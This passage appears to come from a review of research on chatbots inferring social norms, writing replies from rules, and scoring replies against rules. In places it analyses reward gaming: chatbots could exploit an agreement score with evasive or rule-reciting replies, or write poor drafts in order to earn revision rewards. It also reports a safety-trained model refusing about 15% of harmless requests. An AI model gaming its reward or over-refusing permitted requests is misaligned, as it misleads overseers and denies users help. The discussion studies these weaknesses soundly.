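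With no special instructions, most of the eight models followed the rule in fewer than 37% of the chats, and the best, Claude Fable 5, did so in 47.4%. When the prompt mentioned that a repeated pattern or norm might be relevant, without specifying it, Claude Fable 5 rose to 81.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 84.2%. These two models could evidently work out the norm but often didn't look for it. The hint made little difference to GPT-5.5 and lowered Mistral Medium 3.1's score. The starting scores are low partly because Winiarek and colleagues kept only chats in which an ordinary polite answer would break the rule. The exact percentages are also uncertain because there were so few chats.

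Zhang and colleagues had models write the norms out, which makes their system the closest recent counterpart to Canary. They trained a generator based on Qwen3.5-9B on 1,290 short scenarios. Many of the norms appeared in three versions of a scenario: one in which the person has not yet acted, one in which they follow the norm, and one in which they break it. Because the norm is the same in all three, the generator has to learn what people expect in a situation, regardless of what the person does.

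A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored the generated norms against reference norms from 0 to 1. The results on two of the test sets were:

| Method, all with Qwen3.5-9B | SafeWorld (cultural norms) | Moral Stories (everyday morality) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.478 | 0.798 |
| Three examples in the prompt | 0.571 | 0.852 |
| Retrieved norms in the prompt | 0.443 to 0.451 | 0.792 to 0.794 |
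| Trained generator | 0.586 | 0.831 |

Moral Stories, a collection of short narratives with a norm for each, is closer to rules of thumb. The model did well on it even without special training, and three examples in the prompt helped more than the training did. Retrieved norms made the model slightly worse on both sets. Cultural norms were much harder for every method, and training gave only a small advantage there over the three examples.

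Two human annotators also found no clear difference between the prompted and trained generators. Without knowing which system had supplied the norms, they read Qwen3.5-4B's replies to 50 SafeWorld questions. An expected norm appeared in 75% of the replies based on the prompted generator, 73% of those based on the trained one, and 51% of those written without supplied norms. So a developer in 2026 may not need to train a rule generator, which was the main expense of building Canary.

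Larger commercial models can also supply the norms. When Claude Opus 5.5 wrote them, 84.3% of the small model's replies to the full set of SafeWorld questions included an expected norm, compared with 76.8% when the trained generator wrote them. But a smaller share of the norms in those replies matched the references, 49.4% compared with 53.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 seems to have found the expected norm more often but also led the small model to mention more norms that the references lacked. Some of these may have been valid, because the references don't list every valid norm.

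None of these systems decides which norm should take priority when several apply. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their generator cannot reliably measure its own confidence or resolve conflicts between norms, so it passes whatever it generates to the model that writes the reply.

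## Writing the reply from the rule

Once a chatbot has a rule, a model has to turn it into a reply that fits the conversation. Developers have done this in three ways: a single model writes the rule and then the reply, a separate program puts the rule into the prompt of a general language model, or a model drafts a reply and then edits it to fit the rule.

### One model writes both

Prost, the chatbot that Kim and colleagues trained on ProsocialDialog in 2022, has 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns. They started from the PushShift Transformer, a model trained on 1.5 billion Reddit examples, and trained it further on ProsocialDialog and six collections of ordinary conversation. They warned that a chatbot trained on ProsocialDialog alone could become too negative.

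Prost writes a rule before its reply for troubling turns, and only the reply for casual ones. Kim and colleagues compared it with its response-only twin and with a Prost that received the gold rule. The automatic scores on the test conversations were:

| Version of Prost | BLEU-4 | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only the reply | 3.98 | 30.30 | 6.31 |
| Writes a rule, then the reply | 4.13 | 31.13 | 6.22 |
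| Writes the reply from the gold rule | 4.51 | 32.78 | 6.16 |

Each step down the table brings a small improvement. Prost gained 0.15 points of BLEU-4 by writing its own rule, a little over a quarter of the 0.53 points that came with the gold rule. Part of the gold rule's advantage is an artefact, because the crowd worker wrote the reference reply from that rule and sometimes reused its words. In the classmate conversation, for example, the reply repeats "look out for others". A model that repeats the gold rule's words will score higher on word overlap even if its reply is no better.

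The perplexity scores show how little the rule changed the model's expectations. Perplexity is an average per token (a word or word fragment), so for a reply of 20 tokens the difference between 6.31 and 6.16 compounds to

(6.31 / 6.16)²⁰ ≈ 1.6

When given the gold rule, Prost assigned the worker's reply a probability only about 1.6 times as high as the response-only model did. Evidently, most of what the rule contains either was predictable from the conversation or made little difference to the wording.

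Oddly, in an appendix where Kim and colleagues compare possible base models for Prost, the PushShift Transformer has exactly the same F1 and perplexity as Prost with the gold rule. They may have given all the base models gold rules in that comparison. If they did not, a plain model trained on the replies would have beaten both versions that have to work without a gold rule.

In the head-to-head evaluation on 400 test conversations, judges compared the two versions without gold rules:

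| Question | Reply only better | Tie | Rule and reply better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 12.9% | 69.8% | 17.1% |
| Engaged | 12.7% | 70.7% | 16.4% |
| Coherent | 12.7% | 71.6% | 15.6% |
| Overall | 21.9% | 48.3% | 29.6% |

The version that writes a rule won on four of the five questions and narrowly lost on the fifth, respect. Ties were by far the most common result on the specific questions. Both versions had learned from the same prosocial replies, and some of the 400 conversations were probably casual, where neither version writes a rule.

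### How firm the gaps are

A sign test gives a rough idea of whether these gaps could be due to chance. It leaves out the ties and starts from the assumption that each version is equally likely to win any remaining pair. If *n* pairs have a winner and one version wins *W* of them, the distance from an even split, in standard deviations, is

z = (W − n/2) / (√n / 2)

On prosociality, 17.1% and 12.9% of 400 are about 68 and 52 wins, so *n* is 120 and *z* is 1.46. Two equally good versions would produce a gap at least this large about 17% of the time. On overall quality the wins are about 118 and 88, *z* is 2.09, and the probability is about 4%. (Both probabilities include the usual small correction for counting whole wins.)

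This calculation assumes one independent vote per conversation, which is probably wrong. With 400 votes, each vote would be worth 0.25 percentage points, so shares such as 17.1% and 12.9% could not occur. Kim and colleagues don't give the number of judges per pair, but three is plausible, since three workers also chose each safety label. With 1,200 independent votes, the probabilities would fall to about 1% for prosociality and well below 0.1% for overall quality. But judges who see the same pair tend to agree, so the right probabilities lie somewhere between these and the ones calculated from 400 votes.

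The overall preference for the rule version is therefore probably real, but the prosociality gap is less certain. Both results are open to further doubt because judges answered five questions, which makes it more likely that at least one impressive result would appear by chance. Kim and colleagues also report only one trained model of each kind, and retraining might have moved the scores in either direction.

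Even if the gaps are real, they are modest. The version with rules won about 57% of the pairs that had a winner, on both prosociality and overall quality. Prost beat other models by much more, winning 73% of such pairs on prosociality against DialoGPT trained on the same conversations, 81% against Instruct GPT-3 and 87% against GPT-3. The two GPT-3 models had seen no examples from ProsocialDialog and had no instruction to be prosocial. Training on good replies and the choice of base model seem to have mattered more than writing the rule down. The rule made a bigger difference on offensive Reddit comments, where the version with rules disagreed with the speaker in 38.7% of its replies, compared with 14.8% for the version without them.

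Das and Srihari (2024), in *Improving Dialog Safety using Socially Aware Contrastive Learning*, found a similarly modest benefit in ordinary conversation. They trained T5-base, which has only 220 million parameters, on ProsocialDialog and then on friendly chat, once with a generated rule added to each context and once without. They tested both versions on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about emotional experiences. A classifier labeled 13.7% of the replies as needing some degree of caution or intervention with rules, and 15.4% without. BLEU-4 was 4.97 with rules and 4.23 without.

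These figures average five runs, so they are steadier than a single comparison, but the classifier agreed only moderately with human checks. Das and Srihari also had a separate model write unpleasant replies, and trained the chatbot to make its own replies unlike them. This part of the method mattered more, as the flagged share rose to 22.5% when they left out the bad examples.

### Putting the rule in another model's prompt

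A developer must own a chatbot to train it to write rules. Kim and colleagues also tried having Canary write the rule and GPT-3 write the reply, without training GPT-3 any further. They took 600 test conversations that Canary had labelled as something other than casual and gave each one to GPT-3 with two different prompts.

The bare prompt began "The following is a conversation between Speaker 1 and Speaker 2." The conversation followed, and GPT-3 had to fill in Speaker 2's turn. The rule prompt added one sentence after the opening. That sentence began "Speaker 2 is trying to gently explain" and ended with Canary's rule, for example "You should look out for others."

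Judges preferred the replies from the rule prompt two to three times as often as those from the bare prompt, on both prosociality and overall quality. The pattern was similar when Instruct GPT-3 wrote the replies. On the other questions, the replies from the rule prompt were better or about as good.

Besides supplying a rule, the extra sentence gives Speaker 2 a purpose, which is to explain something gently. The bare prompt gives Speaker 2 no purpose, so GPT-3 continues the conversation as an average stranger might, and strangers on the internet often agree. The words about explaining gently could make a reply more prosocial on their own, whatever rule follows them.

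Kim and colleagues ran a control that helps separate the two effects, comparing GPT-3 given Canary's rules with GPT-3 given irrelevant or random rules. Judges preferred the replies based on Canary's rules in 55.7% of cases and those based on the unsuitable rules in 28.4%, which leaves about 16% for ties. If the wording around the rule stayed the same, the difference must come from the rule itself. The paper doesn't report the number of pairs, but even with only 100, a split of about 56 to 28 would be very unlikely by chance.

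So the content of the rule matters, but the control doesn't show how much a good rule improves on having no rule, because a random rule can make the reply worse. If someone admits to ignoring an overdose and the prompt has Speaker 2 gently explaining that it's rude to be late, the reply will be confusing, and almost any relevant reply will beat it. The missing comparison is a prompt with the same gentle purpose but no rule, such as "Speaker 2 is trying to gently encourage Speaker 1 to do the right thing." GPT-3 might have inferred the norm from that.

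The same problem affects the comparison with Instruct GPT-3. Without rules, Instruct GPT-3 beat GPT-3 on all five questions. With Canary's rules, GPT-3 was about equal to Instruct GPT-3 on overall quality and better on prosociality. Kim and colleagues concluded that Canary could close the gap, even though OpenAI had trained Instruct GPT-3 much further. But Instruct GPT-3 had learned to follow instructions, and in this comparison it got the bare prompt, which contained no instructions.

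The choice of conversations also favours the rules. Kim and colleagues used only conversations that Canary had flagged, and Canary had been trained on the same collection the test conversations came from. The results therefore don't cover troubling remarks that Canary missed, and they include few ordinary conversations, where an unnecessary rule could make the reply worse.

### Rules against a well-instructed model

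Cho, Liu and colleagues (2023), an outside group, later tested Canary in *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?* They took 20 heated Reddit threads and asked crowd workers to continue them as the person who had posted the controversial comment. A chatbot acted as moderator and replied three times. The workers then rated how specific and fair it had been, and whether it had made them more cooperative and respectful.

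Two of the moderators used COSMO, a later chatbot from Kim and collaborators, one with Canary's rules and one without. The other three used GPT-4. One was only asked to respond as a moderator, another had a prompt based on nonviolent communication, and the third had a prompt based on the questioning style of cognitive behavioural therapy. The GPT-4 moderators did significantly better than both COSMO moderators on all four ratings, and the one with the questioning prompt did best.

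GPT-4 was a much stronger model than COSMO, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of rules. It does show that a small chatbot with a relevant rule could not match a strong one with general advice on how to talk to people. None of the moderators made the workers much more respectful or cooperative. Each moderator received only about 36 ratings, and the workers were acting.

GPT-4 received the same advice in every conversation, and that advice was about how to talk, whereas Canary's rules are judgments of what the other speaker did. *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tested norms about how to talk, in a comparison like the one between the two versions of Prost. It used the philosopher H. P. Grice's four principles of cooperative conversation: give enough information, say what is true, be relevant and be clear. It also added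 a norm for working out what a speaker means when they break one of the four.

The task was a grid puzzle in which a person wants a gem behind locked doors and tells a GPT-4 agent which keys to fetch. Of the 55 instructions, 20 were clear, and the others were incomplete, impossible, irrelevant or ambiguous. Both prompts included a description of the grid, a request for step-by-step reasoning and 14 worked examples.

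The prompt with norms also explained them, and it required GPT-4 to say which norm, if any, an instruction broke and give its reasons before writing the response. Its examples included this step. The other prompt asked for the response directly.

In one case, the person asked, "Can you pass me the red keys?" The gem was behind two red doors. With norms, GPT-4 noted that the instruction didn't give the number of keys, worked out that the person needed two, and fetched two. Without norms, it fetched one.

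| Measure | With norms | Without norms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions | 95.27% | 74.73% |
| Relevance of the response | 96.36% | 76.36% |
| Clarity of the response | 96.82% | 80.91% |
| Average length in characters | 228 | 401 |

This is a much larger gain than Prost's. One likely reason is that the prompt with norms contains information that the other one lacks, including what can go wrong with an instruction and what to do about it. Naming the fault also helps determine how to respond, since an ambiguous request needs a clarifying question, while an incomplete one can often be completed by guessing. A rule such as "You should look out for others" seldom determines the response so directly.

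The figures need some caution because the first author did all the ratings alone, and the extra line about norms makes the two kinds of output easy to tell apart. The responses may be shorter partly because some of their reasoning moved to the line about the norm. Saad and colleagues also changed the explanation, the examples and the extra reasoning step together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

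### Drafting first and editing afterwards

In both arrangements the rule comes before the reply. A model can also write a draft, compare it with the rule and revise it. This lets the model find faults in a draft, which may be easier than avoiding them in advance.

*SPRI* uses a critic model to check the reply, as it does for the generated principles. The critic scores the draft from 1 to 5 against the principles and explains its score, and the model that wrote the draft revises it. This repeats until the score reaches 4 or four rounds have passed.

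The researchers tested this on 30 Reddit posts from people seeking emotional support. The models had to help each person see the situation differently, a technique psychologists call cognitive reappraisal. GPT-4 then rated how well the replies followed guidelines by professional psychologists and how empathetic they were. SPRI's replies scored on average 6.1% higher on the guidelines and 8.4% higher on empathy than replies to a simple request for help with reappraisal.

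The most useful control revised its reply six times without any principles, following only a request to do better. Replies written from the psychologists' own guidelines scored 11.3% higher than unrevised replies to the simple request and 16.3% higher than the repeatedly revised ones. By this measure, revising without principles made the replies slightly worse, so the gain must have come from the principles.

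SPRI had one of the psychologists' guidelines as an example, which gave it an advantage on a score that measured agreement with those guidelines. This is less of a problem for the empathy score, but a language model assigned that score and there were only 30 posts.

In SPRI, the model works out suitable principles from one person's message. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which a model has to infer a norm by watching others. A small model, Gemma-3 4B, joins two other AI agents that discuss difficult exam questions. The two agents follow a hidden norm, such as including a smiley or writing "brimble" instead of "because". If the newcomer's message breaks the norm, they answer only "No response", so the newcomer misses their reasoning. The researchers made the norms arbitrary so that no model could know them from training.

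Keeping a record of earlier discussions wasn't enough for the newcomer to learn the norms, even when the researchers used a frontier model. They then added an editor, a separate model that rewrites the newcomer's draft before the others see it. Two of their editors differ in the same way as the two versions of Prost:

- Direct Edit sees past discussions and the draft. Its prompt asks for an edit that makes the draft fit the communication patterns in those discussions, and it never states a rule.
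- Infer + Edit works in two steps. One call to the model summarises the norm in a sentence or two, and another call edits the draft to satisfy that summary.

Direct Edit was more reliable than Infer + Edit. With Direct Edit, the newcomer followed the norm 61.4% of the time on average. With Infer + Edit, the rate depended heavily on the model that did the editing. It was 63.3% with Gemma 4 31B, 11.9% with GPT-5 Nano and 5.9% with Qwen3 8B. In this setting, stating the rule did not help the capable model and made the weak ones much worse. Wynn and colleagues attribute the poor results to errors in the written summary, since the second call can only apply the norm it has been given.

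How often the newcomer followed a norm also depended on the type of norm. It followed norms that required one small change, such as adding a symbol or a set phrase, 60.8% of the time. It followed norms about the whole message, such as a length limit, 31.7% of the time, and norms that required a word to appear an exact number of times only 17.2% of the time. Much of the advice a chatbot needs in a troubling conversation concerns the whole reply. An editor can easily add a sentence about looking out for others, but making a harsh reply sympathetic means rewriting most of it.

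Wynn and colleagues then gave the other agents personal habits unrelated to the norm, such as using a star symbol when the norm required a lightning bolt. The editors copied the habits along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best tended to copy the most. The mistake was visible in the summaries that some editors wrote. When the norm was to include a light-bulb emoji, one summary also told the newcomer to use stars and the word "side". Two editors with more elaborate designs, which paid attention to the messages the group had ignored, copied somewhat less but did not solve the problem.

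The researchers also tried making copying harder. They limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying is harder, but the editors didn't become more selective. With Gemma 4 31B as editor, the share of correct answers and the rate of norm-following both fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues take this as evidence that the models imitate without understanding which behaviour the group enforces. The long habits also buried the norm in more text, which may account for some of the fall.

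These failures to infer a norm don't apply directly to conversations in which someone mentions an overdose, because a language model has already learned the norms that person relies on. They are more relevant to developers who want a chatbot to learn the standards of a workplace or online community from the group's past messages. A summary of those standards is likely to include accidental habits, so somebody should read it before the chatbot follows it.

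### What has replaced Prost

Kim and colleagues no longer recommend Prost. In their public repository, they direct users to COSMO, which they call "significantly better" without giving figures. They describe COSMO in *SODA* (2022). The largest version of COSMO has 11 billion parameters, about four times as many as Prost.

COSMO doesn't write a rule before it answers. It learned to write a reply from a description of the situation, *n*, an instruction about its role, *i*, and the conversation:

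p(u | n, i, c)

A developer can give COSMO a description of the situation and an instruction about its role, such as to imagine that it is Madeleine talking to her coach. Cho and colleagues showed that Canary's rules can be added to these inputs. COSMO's makers included the 2022 dataset ProsocialDialog in its training data to counter chatbots' usual tendency to agree with unethical remarks. They kept the dataset's prosocial replies but dropped the requirement that the model generate a rule before each one.

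COSMO is now an old model. A developer today would more often put a list of written rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot reads before every conversation. Recent research tries to make models follow such lists better. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to draft a reply, criticise it against the supplied principles and write a final version in one pass.

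The training had two phases:

1. The model learned the format from examples. GPT-4.1 had written the criticism and revisions in them, and two thirds of the examples revised the draft while the rest kept it.
2. The model practised by trial and error, with another language model as judge. It earned a reward when its final version was better than its draft, and also when its draft was better than the reply of the original, untrained model. Without the reward for good drafts, it could have learned to write poor drafts that were easy to improve.

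Each example gave the model 8 to 15 principles drawn at random from a pool of 125, so memorising a fixed set would not have been enough. Bell and colleagues then tested five models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on principles that had not appeared in training. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared each trained model's replies with those of the original model, which had the same principles in its system prompt. It preferred the trained model's replies in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons. The trained models won less often, in 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons, when a prompt told the original model to draft, criticise and revise.

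Some of this advantage came from revising more often. The trained models changed their drafts over 90% of the time, while the prompted models did so 21% to 99% of the time. When Bell and colleagues counted only the cases where both models revised, the trained models' win rates ranged from 55.0% to 82.9%, and for two of the five models the result was too close to 50% to rule out chance.

Results outside the training material also varied. On financial questions, with principles from professional ethics, one model won only 51.5% of comparisons with the simple system prompt, and another won 82.4%. People who judged a smaller sample also favored the trained model, preferring it in about 85% of comparisons. The language model judge preferred it in 91%, so that judge may have been slightly too generous.

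The final replies averaged 568 tokens, twice the 284 from prompted revision. The judge's preference didn't depend on length, because the win rates hardly changed when only replies shorter than the opponent's were compared. Still, a user who mentions a quarrel may not want twice as much text.

Unlike rules of thumb, most of these principles describe the reply, for example "generate responses that are friendly", and don't cover whether the user's action was right. The same training could perhaps work with rules of thumb, but Bell and colleagues didn't test it. Their models also have no explicit way to rank the principles, so a developer can't specify which one takes priority when two conflict.

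## Scoring a reply against a rule

Developers can also check whether a chatbot's reply fits a rule after the chatbot has written it. They can use the result to evaluate a finished chatbot or as a reward during training. Both uses require examples of replies that people have compared with rules. The main source is the Moral Integrity Corpus, which also supplied the rule generator described earlier.

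### Replies and rules in the Moral Integrity Corpus

Ziems and colleagues took replies that chatbots had already given and asked workers for a rule explaining what was right or wrong about each one. In ProsocialDialog, the rule came before the reply.

The questions came from r/AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions. Ziems and colleagues kept 217,700 that seemed to invite a moral opinion and posed each one to BlenderBot, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo, an open-source counterpart of GPT-3. They filtered out replies that made no sense or had no moral content, and workers annotated about 38,000 of the remaining question-reply pairs.

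Three workers looked at each pair independently. Each wrote one rule of thumb and then answered questions about it:

- *Agreement.* Does the reply agree with the rule, disagree with it, or neither?
- *Consensus.* What share of people worldwide would accept the rule? The five options ran from under 1% to over 99%.
- *Severity.* How serious is it to break the rule, from 1 (fine) to 5 (worst)?

The corpus contains about 99,000 distinct rules. Consensus and severity are separate because a rule can be minor even if almost everyone accepts it. In one example, someone asks why so many horror films start with a family moving into a cheap, run-down house, and the chatbot answers that most horror films tell a true story. The worker wrote the rule "It is unhelpful to make up facts" and thought over 99% of people would accept it, but gave it the lowest severity.

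Each worker also wrote a new answer to the question, which had to be neutral or in line with the worker's own rule. One chatbot replied that it would kill the love of its life for a million dollars, and the worker's version was "No amount of money could convince me to kill my love." Ziems and colleagues wanted future moderation systems to suggest better replies as well as block bad ones.

Researchers still train models on these rewritten answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, used 23,600 examples from the corpus to teach small models to correct replies. The model identifies the actions a reply implies, their likely consequences and the moral value they violate, then rewrites the reply. This is meant to stop models from relying on obvious cues. For instance, a model may reject an open threat against immigrants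 but accept a sneering offer to donate a boat for their journey home.

Ziems and colleagues say the corpus describes the moral assumptions in chatbots' replies and doesn't rule on which are correct. This caution is justified, because all the workers lived in the United States and only about a quarter leaned conservative. They ask users not to treat the judgments as moral advice, and they leave moderation decisions to experts later on. But they also planned to use the corpus to train models that penalise immoral replies. A developer who does this has to decide which rules count, and is then using the corpus to rule on which moral assumptions are correct.

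Ziems and colleagues trained two classifiers, BERT and ALBERT, on the annotations to see whether a program could make the workers' judgments. In judging whether a reply agrees with a rule, both had an F1 of 76.0 out of 100, compared with 82.9 for people. The classifiers came closer than people did to the workers' ratings of severity and consensus. ALBERT's predictions had correlations of 0.59 with the severity ratings and 0.44 with the consensus ratings, compared with 0.30 and 0.17 for people. People evidently find it much easier to agree on whether a reply fits a rule than on how much the rule matters.

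### The agreement score

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MoralDial*, turned the corpus into an automatic score. They trained a classifier, RoBERTa, to read a question *c*, a reply *u* and a rule *r* and estimate the probabilities that the reply agrees with the rule, disagrees with it or is neutral. The agreement score is

AS(c, u, r) = P(agree | c, u, r) − P(disagree | c, u, r)

The score runs from −1 for certain disagreement to 1 for certain agreement. A score near 0 usually means that the reply has little to do with the rule, but it can also mean that the classifier finds agreement and disagreement equally likely.

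Most rules are open to dispute, so Sun and colleagues didn't expect a good chatbot to agree with all of them. For their main measure, the safety score, they used only rules with the highest ratings for both consensus and severity. This left 13,950 rules from the Moral Integrity Corpus and 14,757 from Social Chemistry. For each reply, a search finds the five rules closest to it in meaning, and the safety score is the lowest of the five agreement scores:

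S(c, u) = minᵢ AS(c, u, rᵢ)

In an invented example with three rules, a user asks, "Would you tell anyone if your friend drove home drunk?" The chatbot replies, "No, I'd keep quiet, but I'd take the keys next time."

| Rule | P(agree) | P(neutral) | P(disagree) | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's wrong to drive drunk. | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| You should look out for your friends. | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
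| You should speak up when lives are in danger. | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.60 |

The safety score is the minimum of the three scores, −0.60. Their average would be about 0.12, which would make the reply look acceptable. With the minimum, a chatbot can't make up for breaking one serious rule by agreeing with several others.

### Training on arguments about morals

Sun and colleagues also trained chatbots on the corpus. They rearranged its questions, replies, rules and rewritten answers into four kinds of short conversation, using stock phrases such as "Why do you say that?" to join the parts.

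| Conversation | What the chatbot learns to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Answer a moral question acceptably | 147,305 |
| Explanation | Give a rule as its reason when the user asks why | 179,397 |
| Revision | Change its answer when the user objects and cites a rule | 43,049 |
| Inference | Apply the same rule to a new question | 14,198 |

Prost writes its rule before the reply, whereas a MoralDial chatbot states one only when the user asks for a reason. Sun and colleagues trained small versions of BlenderBot and DialoGPT first on rules from Social Chemistry, then on these conversations. They mixed in ordinary conversations so that the chatbots would not lose their ability to chat. For comparison, they trained other copies on the ordinary conversations alone.

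These are the 2022 results on the test questions, with scores multiplied by 100. The explanation score measures how well the chatbot's answer agrees with the rule it gives as its reason.

| Chatbot | Safety score | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, original | −1.1 | 44.9 |
| BlenderBot, ordinary conversations only | −4.3 | 54.9 |
| BlenderBot, MoralDial training | 12.5 | 68.3 |
| DialoGPT, original | −25.5 | −10.2 |
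| DialoGPT, ordinary conversations only | −16.7 | 3.3 |
| DialoGPT, MoralDial training | 7.3 | 66.0 |

The training clearly raised both scores. When Sun and colleagues left out the answer conversations, BlenderBot's safety score was only 2.0, so most of the safety gain came from training on acceptable answers, not from the ordinary conversations. BlenderBot's score for applying a rule to a new question hardly changed, from 46.4 before training to 47.5 after.

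A safety score of 12.5 is still low on a scale from −100 to 100. On average, the trained BlenderBot's replies agreed only slightly with the rule they fitted worst. The average doesn't show how many replies still broke a serious rule.

### Weaknesses of the score

RoBERTa chose the right class for 78.4% of the test examples, whereas always answering "neutral" would have been right for about 45%. Some of the examples were probably easy, because Sun and colleagues had added neutral ones by pairing replies with random rules, and such mismatches are easier to spot than subtle disagreements.

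Taking the minimum makes these errors more important. If RoBERTa's errors were independent, the probability of at least one among five judgments would be

1 − 0.784⁵ ≈ 0.70

The real figure is probably lower, because errors on similar rules tend to occur together, and confusing "agree" with "neutral" does less harm than a false "disagree". But a single false "disagree" is enough to make a good reply fail.

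The score also favours evasive replies. In the invented example, the reply "That's a tricky one" would be roughly neutral towards all three rules and score about 0, well above the reply that offers to take the keys. A chatbot that gave only such replies would probably have scored higher than the original BlenderBot, which averaged −1.1.

A reply that repeats the rules might score even higher. "Drunk driving is wrong, and you should speak up when lives are in danger" agrees with two of the three rules and conflicts with none. To guard against empty repetition, Sun and colleagues paraphrased some sentences by translating them into another language and back, and trained RoBERTa to label a reply and its paraphrase as neutral. A reply that consists only of the rule may therefore score near 0. But this precaution probably doesn't catch a reply that recites the rule along with a few other words,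 and the score doesn't penalise lecturing. Sun and colleagues didn't test recited rules, so how much a chatbot could raise its score this way is unknown.

The search can miss relevant rules because it uses only the reply. "I would do it for the money" is an appalling answer to the question about killing the love of your life, but a search based on those words would probably find rules about greed. RoBERTa also sees the question, but it can only judge the rules that the search has found. In an example from the paper, a user asks about jumping a red light and the trained BlenderBot answers that it's not a good idea "to drive under the influence of red lights". Two of the five rules found for this muddled reply are about drink-driving.

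The explanation score measures only consistency, so a chatbot that defends theft and then explains that it's fine to take what you want would score well.

The Moral Integrity Corpus supplied both the training conversations and most of the evidence that the training worked. The test questions were new to the chatbots, and Sun and colleagues didn't use RoBERTa's scores in training, so the chatbots couldn't directly learn to exploit its errors. But RoBERTa and the chatbots learned from the same workers' judgments, so RoBERTa's scores can't reveal a bias that the workers shared. People who talked to both versions of BlenderBot rated the trained one's moral views as more widely acceptable, which gives the result some independent support.

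Sun and colleagues suggested using the scores as a training reward in future. The scores' weaknesses would then matter much more, because the chatbot would learn to do whatever raises its reward.

### Rules as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a chatbot writes replies, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Google's DeepMind used rules to score replies in this way when training Sparrow, a chatbot that answers factual questions. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) gave it 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice," in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. Like most of Bell and colleagues' principles, these rules concern the chatbot's own replies.

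Glaese and colleagues showed each worker one rule, asked them to get the chatbot, Sparrow, to break it, and had them record whether it did. They used these records to train a single rule-conditional reward model, which takes a conversation and any one of the rules and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke that rule. They trained another model to predict which replies people preferred. Sparrow's reward was the preference score plus the average score over all the rules.

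An average is more forgiving than MoralDial's minimum. Suppose the model is 95% sure that a reply follows 22 of the rules but only 5% sure that it follows the last one. The average is

(22 × 0.95 + 0.05) / 23 ≈ 0.91

The average is only slightly below the 0.95 of a reply that follows every rule, while the minimum would be 0.05. Averaging is less sensitive to a single mistake by the reward model, but it also lowers the score only a little for a single serious breach.

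Glaese and colleagues also tested whether many specific rules work better than one general rule against harmful statements. Two people judged each of 1,078 conversations. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53 when they were asked about specific rules and 0.37 when asked about the general one. A reward model that used the specific rules also detected violations better than a general safety classifier trained on the same conversations. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random violation above a random harmless conversation, was 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the classifier. With half the training data, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69.

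Specific rules leave gaps. Workers trying to break the general rule produced at least 19 conversations, out of 566, with harms that no specific rule covered.

After training, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so. People judged these conversations, so this result doesn't depend on the reward model used to train the chatbot. Training on preferences alone had made the replies more popular but also made the chatbot break the rules more often. Sparrow improved on most of the rules, but not on those against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical or legal advice.

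OpenAI later replaced most of the human judgments with a language model. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, split the company's policy into short statements that a grader model can mark as true or false. One is that the reply contains an apology, and another is that it's judgmental, as in "That request is reprehensible." The total reward is

R_total = R_pref + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ

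Here R_pref is the score from an ordinary model of human preferences, φᵢ is the grader's probability that statement *i* is true of the reply, and wᵢ is a weight. Mu and colleagues set the weights so that, where possible, better replies score at least 1 point higher than worse ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the preference model gives a lecturing refusal 2.5 points and a short, polite refusal 2.0. The grader's probability of "judgmental" is 0.9 for the lecture and 0.05 for the polite reply. With a weight of −2, the lecture drops to 0.7 and the polite reply to 1.9, so the polite reply now scores higher. In OpenAI's system, a reply can therefore take the right position and still lose reward for being preachy. MoralDial's score has no term of this kind.

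Mu and colleagues compared a model trained this way with one trained on human safety ratings and one trained only to be helpful. In a blind evaluation by people, the results were:

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training on human ratings made the model safest but also led it to refuse about 15% of harmless requests. The rule-based rewards gave a better balance and needed only 518 labelled replies to tune the grader's instructions. But the comparison may partly reflect how the researchers collected the human ratings. Their first set had too few examples of bad refusals, and the model trained on it refused every harmless request in the test, so they corrected the data.

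Mu and colleagues admit that their automatic tests overlap with the training signal, since both use the same kind of grader. The blind evaluation helps address this, although the evaluators were members of the research team. On the automatic tests, rule-based rewards again had the best balance, but the scores were lower, at 94.0% for safety and 95.0% for answering safe requests.

The method depended heavily on the quality of the grader. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and a much smaller one judged 68.1% correctly. Mu and colleagues also warn that the method suits behaviour that short statements can capture and would be harder to use for something like the quality of an essay. A refusal is fairly easy to describe this way, but a sympathetic reply to someone who regrets a quarrel is probably harder, as an essay is.

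### Scoring with model judges in 2025 and 2026

Developers now often write a separate list of criteria for each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question and used them directly as the reward. These criteria differ from rules of thumb, but scoring a reply against them works the same way as scoring it against several rules at once, and researchers have used this method to test what happens when a model trains on such a score.

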